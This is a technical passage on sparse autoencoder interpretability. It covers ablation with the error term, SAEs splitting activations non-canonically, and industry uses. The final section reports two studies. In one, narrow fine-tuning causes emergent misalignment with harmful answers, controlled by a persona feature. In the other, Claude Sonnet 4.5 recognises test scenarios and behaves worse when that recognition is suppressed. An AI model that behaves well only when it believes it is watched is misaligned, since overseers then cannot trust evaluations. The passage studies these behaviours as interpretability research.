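Replacing the autoencoder's reconstruction with its average, while keeping the error term, removes everything the features contribute about the particular prompt. If the model still does the task, the error term or another part of the model carries enough information to do it, so failing to find an important feature is unsurprising. Repeating the test without the error term shows which of the two it is, because nothing else changes.

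After a null result, it makes sense to run this test and then ablate groups of related features before concluding that the feature has no role.

### Different SAEs split the same activation differently

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) gives evidence from two experiments that SAEs do not find the complete and unique list of a model's basic features that researchers had hoped for.

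Stitching moves features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some can replace similar features already there. Others improve the reconstruction when added, which shows that they contain information the smaller SAE lacked.

The other experiment trains a meta-SAE, an SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE. Many features of a large SAE were combinations of features resembling those of a smaller one, so a larger SAE doesn't simply divide the activation into more basic parts.

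This matters for ablation. Suppose that the activation is (1.2, 1.6) and that the score is again its first coordinate:

| | Active features | Effect of ablating each |
|---|---|---|
| SAE A | 1.2 × (1, 0) and 1.6 × (0, 1) | −1.2 and 0 |
| SAE B | 2 × (0.6, 0.8) | −1.2 |

Both SAEs reconstruct the activation perfectly, and both ablations are correct measurements. Ablating one of the active features in SAE A has no effect on the score, while the only active feature in SAE B accounts for all of it. Neither result shows which set of features the model uses, if it uses either.

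Interventions are still informative despite this objection. Removing a given vector has the measured effect whatever the vector is called, which is enough for steering or for removing a bias from a classifier. But the objection weakens claims such as "the model uses 12 features for this task", because the number may change with the SAE. Leask et al. suggest choosing the SAE size that suits the task or looking for a different method of finding basic units. Repeating the experiment with an SAE of another width is an easy way to check a claim about mechanism. The feature indices won't match, but the directions and their effects can be compared.

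### Uses and doubts at the AI companies

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses feature steering to study emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, in which fine-tuning on bad examples from a narrow domain, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers compared feature activations before and after fine-tuning, then steered with the features that had changed. The feature with the strongest effect was associated with morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made a misaligned model behave better.

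This is good evidence that the feature affects the output in the way its label suggests, because the effect appears in both directions and in different models. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning works through this one feature, since other directions in activation space could contribute to the same change.

Anthropic used a similar approach in its 2025 safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often recognised that a scenario was a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on knowing this. The auditors suppressed internal representations related to this recognition, some of which they had found with SAE features, and ran the scenarios again. Misaligned behaviour became more common with some of these edits but not with others. The test depends heavily on how accurately the representations are labelled. A direction associated with noticing tests may also help the model notice suspicious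 requests, and suppressing it could cause bad behaviour by weakening that ability instead.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority. An important reason was an experiment on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear probes on the ordinary activations worked very well, even on kinds of prompts that were not in their training data. Probes limited to a few SAE features did worse on those new kinds of prompts. This is a strong argument against using SAEs to detect a concept that already has labelled examples. It has less bearing on finding unexpected concepts, as OpenAI did, or on measuring the effect of changing a feature. Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 that December.
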